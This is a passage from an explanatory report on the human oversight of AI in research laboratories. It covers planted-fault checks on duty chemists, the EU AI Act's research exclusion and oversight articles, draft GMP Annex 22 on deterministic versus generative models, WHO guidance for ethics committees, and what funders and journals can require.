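| How the laboratory checks their performance | Two planted faults a month | A deliberately altered setting before some scheduled retests | A yearly attempt to trace one published result to its data |

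These invented entries show how the exercise can expose problems. At night the duty chemist is at home, 20 minutes away, and the reactor could overheat in three minutes. A phone alert would tell the chemist about the problem, but the chemist couldn't act on it in time. The laboratory therefore needs an automatic cut-off, and the chemist's overnight job becomes deciding whether to resume the run.

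The duty chemist may be a doctoral student, who would hesitate to stop a supervisor's experiment. The laboratory should put the student's authority to do so in writing and accept that some stops will be unnecessary.

The systemic column has a different weakness. It names two people, and when Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, they found that two formally designated overseers could each leave the work to the other. To reduce this risk, the engineer could handle the reference samples and the model's version, while the senior chemist reads a sample of the traces and checks the peaks.

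Planting two faults a month gives only 24 a year, which is enough to identify a group of duty chemists who miss nearly everything, but too few to distinguish a fair group from a good one.

Gaube and colleagues also tried the template on air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that it clarified responsibilities and exposed risks that people might have overlooked, but they didn't measure whether it reduced harm. They warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of several interacting agents, and that people may need to set limits on such systems before deployment.

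### The EU AI Act and its research exclusion

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts a similar division of duties into law but exempts much scientific research. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research on an AI system before it goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions.

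The exclusion depends on the word "solely". If a chemistry department builds a reaction optimiser only for its own experiments, the Act doesn't apply. It does apply to a general-purpose model that a company sells for many uses, even when scientists use the model for research, as the Act's introductory recitals confirm. A domain agent may combine a laboratory's own wrapper with a company's general-purpose model. The wrapper could then qualify for the exclusion while the company keeps its own legal duties.

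A tool can also lose the exclusion when its purpose changes. A program that classifies tissue images for a study is exempt, but the Act would apply if a company later sold it to hospitals for diagnosis.

Even when the Act applies, its main rules on human oversight cover only high-risk systems. These are mostly AI in certain regulated products and systems for listed uses. The listed uses include some university tasks, such as ranking job applicants and marking students' work, but not comparing oxidants.

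Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. The provider must make it possible for the people overseeing the system to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
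- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider.

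These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Even then, enforcement may be difficult. Gaube and colleagues note that regulators will struggle to turn the oversight requirements into tests. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works and that the overseer has a training certificate, but neither shows that the overseer would notice a fault. Testing overseers with deliberately planted faults would provide better evidence, though Article 26 doesn't require it.

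### Draft Annex 22 on medicine manufacturing

The EU is also writing rules on AI for companies that make medicines, called Annex 22, which would be part of its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The annex covers only manufacturing, so a laboratory searching for new drug molecules would not have to follow it. It is still relevant because it explicitly distinguishes between kinds of AI model.

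Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and an international network of inspectorates developed the draft, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. The European Commission opened a public consultation on it in July 2025.

*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that the draft covers deterministic models with frozen parameters. These models always give the same output for the same input and don't learn while in use. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the draft rules out dynamic, adaptive and probabilistic models, including large language models, for critical manufacturing tasks. Companies could still use language models for non-critical tasks, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

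This distinction differs from the one between narrow and general systems. A trained classifier that inspects vials could qualify once the company freezes it. An optimiser that updates its model after every experiment probably couldn't, even though it performs only one task. Applying the same rule to discovery would exclude the learning that makes a self-driving laboratory useful.

The draft's testing requirements are also hard for language models to meet. Drapeau identifies three:

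| Requirement | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|
| Proof that the test data are independent of the training data | The user doesn't know what the training data contained |
| An explanation of what influenced the output | The model produces its reasons after the fact |
| A threshold based on calibrated confidence | The model's probabilities don't measure factual accuracy |

A laboratory can partly avoid the first difficulty by testing on its own unpublished measurements. If the task is fixed, it can also fit a correction for the third difficulty.

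The text is not yet final. Responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and EMA held an expert workshop on 30 June 2026, followed by a closed session for the drafting group. GMP Publishing reports that the agency is reassessing the restriction and considering what safeguards could replace it. Publication is planned for early 2027, according to minutes published by EMA (2026), so the distinction between deterministic and generative models could still change.

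### The World Health Organization on health research

In July 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Artificial intelligence-related health research*, which gives recommendations on overseeing AI in health research. It covers studies that analyse health data with AI, use AI as a research tool, or test AI products. WHO calls the recommendations "considerations", and they aren't binding.

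The report leaves out drug discovery, which WHO covers in a separate publication. FDA's draft guidance, described earlier, also excludes discovery. A laboratory that builds an agent solely to search for new drug molecules can therefore fall outside both documents, as well as the AI Act and Annex 22.

In most countries, an independent ethics committee reviews research that involves people. WHO identifies several ways AI research can escape effective review. The committee may examine a project before anyone understands its risks. National rules may exempt studies of anonymised public data. Companies may regard their tests as product development and never submit them.

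Committees can also concentrate on the wrong questions. WHO describes a planned study in which a company would use machine learning to look for signs of depression in voice recordings of 25 adolescents. The committee asked who would own the diagnostic tool, who could access the recordings and whether the algorithm might retain information that identified participants. WHO suggests the committee could also have asked what evidence supported the study's scientific validity and whether the adolescents understood how the tool worked.

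WHO suggests that committees ask researchers for a risk assessment, an assessment of the data behind the AI system, and the results of any tests for bias. Researchers should test their tools for errors before involving people, and share negative or inconclusive findings from those tests. They should also disclose which AI tools they used, how they used them, including the prompts, and how well the tools performed.

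WHO proposes matching the amount of testing to how a system is used. A simple program that collects data from a public website may need no performance test. A generative model that produces synthetic patient records for a study needs much closer scrutiny because it can introduce relationships between variables that don't exist in real patients.

WHO doesn't want to give all this work to ethics committees, which already lack resources. One alternative is the national AI group at New Zealand's public health service, which reviews requests to develop AI tools with health data or introduce them into care. Its members cover eight perspectives, including technical, legal, clinical and Māori ones. An internal laboratory can test a tool's accuracy and bias on the service's own data.

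The group considered an algorithm to predict whether a patient was likely to die within six months, one of the criteria for assisted dying in New Zealand. The prediction seemed feasible and potentially accurate, but the group worried about who would see it and whether clinicians would come to rely on it without realising. Few universities could afford a similar group for each department, though several could share one.

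Ethics committees may also use AI to save time, and WHO thinks some members probably use commercial language models already. It cites a study in which four such models gave appropriate information about informed consent but were weaker at identifying risks to participants. A committee that relied on one could make the same mistake it is supposed to prevent researchers from making.

### What funders, biosafety committees and journals can require

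Funders can set conditions before the work begins. WHO suggests that they ask applicants to identify AI-specific risks, disclose possible error rates and complete relevant ethics training. At the end of a project, researchers would report the ethical problems they met and how they handled them. Stanford University has added a review of ethical and social effects to its process for awarding grants.

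WHO does not include biosafety committees, which review work with hazardous organisms and genetic material, among the outside bodies it discusses. Yet research ethics committees mainly protect human participants, so they would usually have no reason to review an agent that designs an enzyme or modifies yeast. Tobias and Wahab recommend that people check biological sequences and strains before each run. This task would suit a biosafety committee, but the recommendation is not binding.

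The journal policies WHO describes mostly concern authorship. One academic publisher doesn't accept language models as authors and tells researchers to document their use in the methods and acknowledgements. One journal allows language models if the authors take complete responsibility for the content. The World Association of Medical Editors also restricts authorship to humans.

These rules make someone answerable for the paper but don't show that anyone checked the work. The code behind a Kosmos report would take many hours to read, so a scientist who takes complete responsibility for the report when submitting it could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for the system's errors.

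WHO recommends that journals require access to raw data or code, as far as possible, so that reviewers can assess the methods. None of the journal rules WHO describes requires an agent's logs, but in Luo and colleagues' experiment the auditor was far more accurate with logs and code than with the paper alone. A journal could start by asking for the trace behind each main claim, which would be much shorter than the full record.

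Editors would then need people to read these traces. WHO cites a survey by the publisher Frontiers in which over half of more than 1,600 researchers said they used AI models for peer review. So a journal that wants a human to examine the traces will have to say so in its instructions to reviewers.
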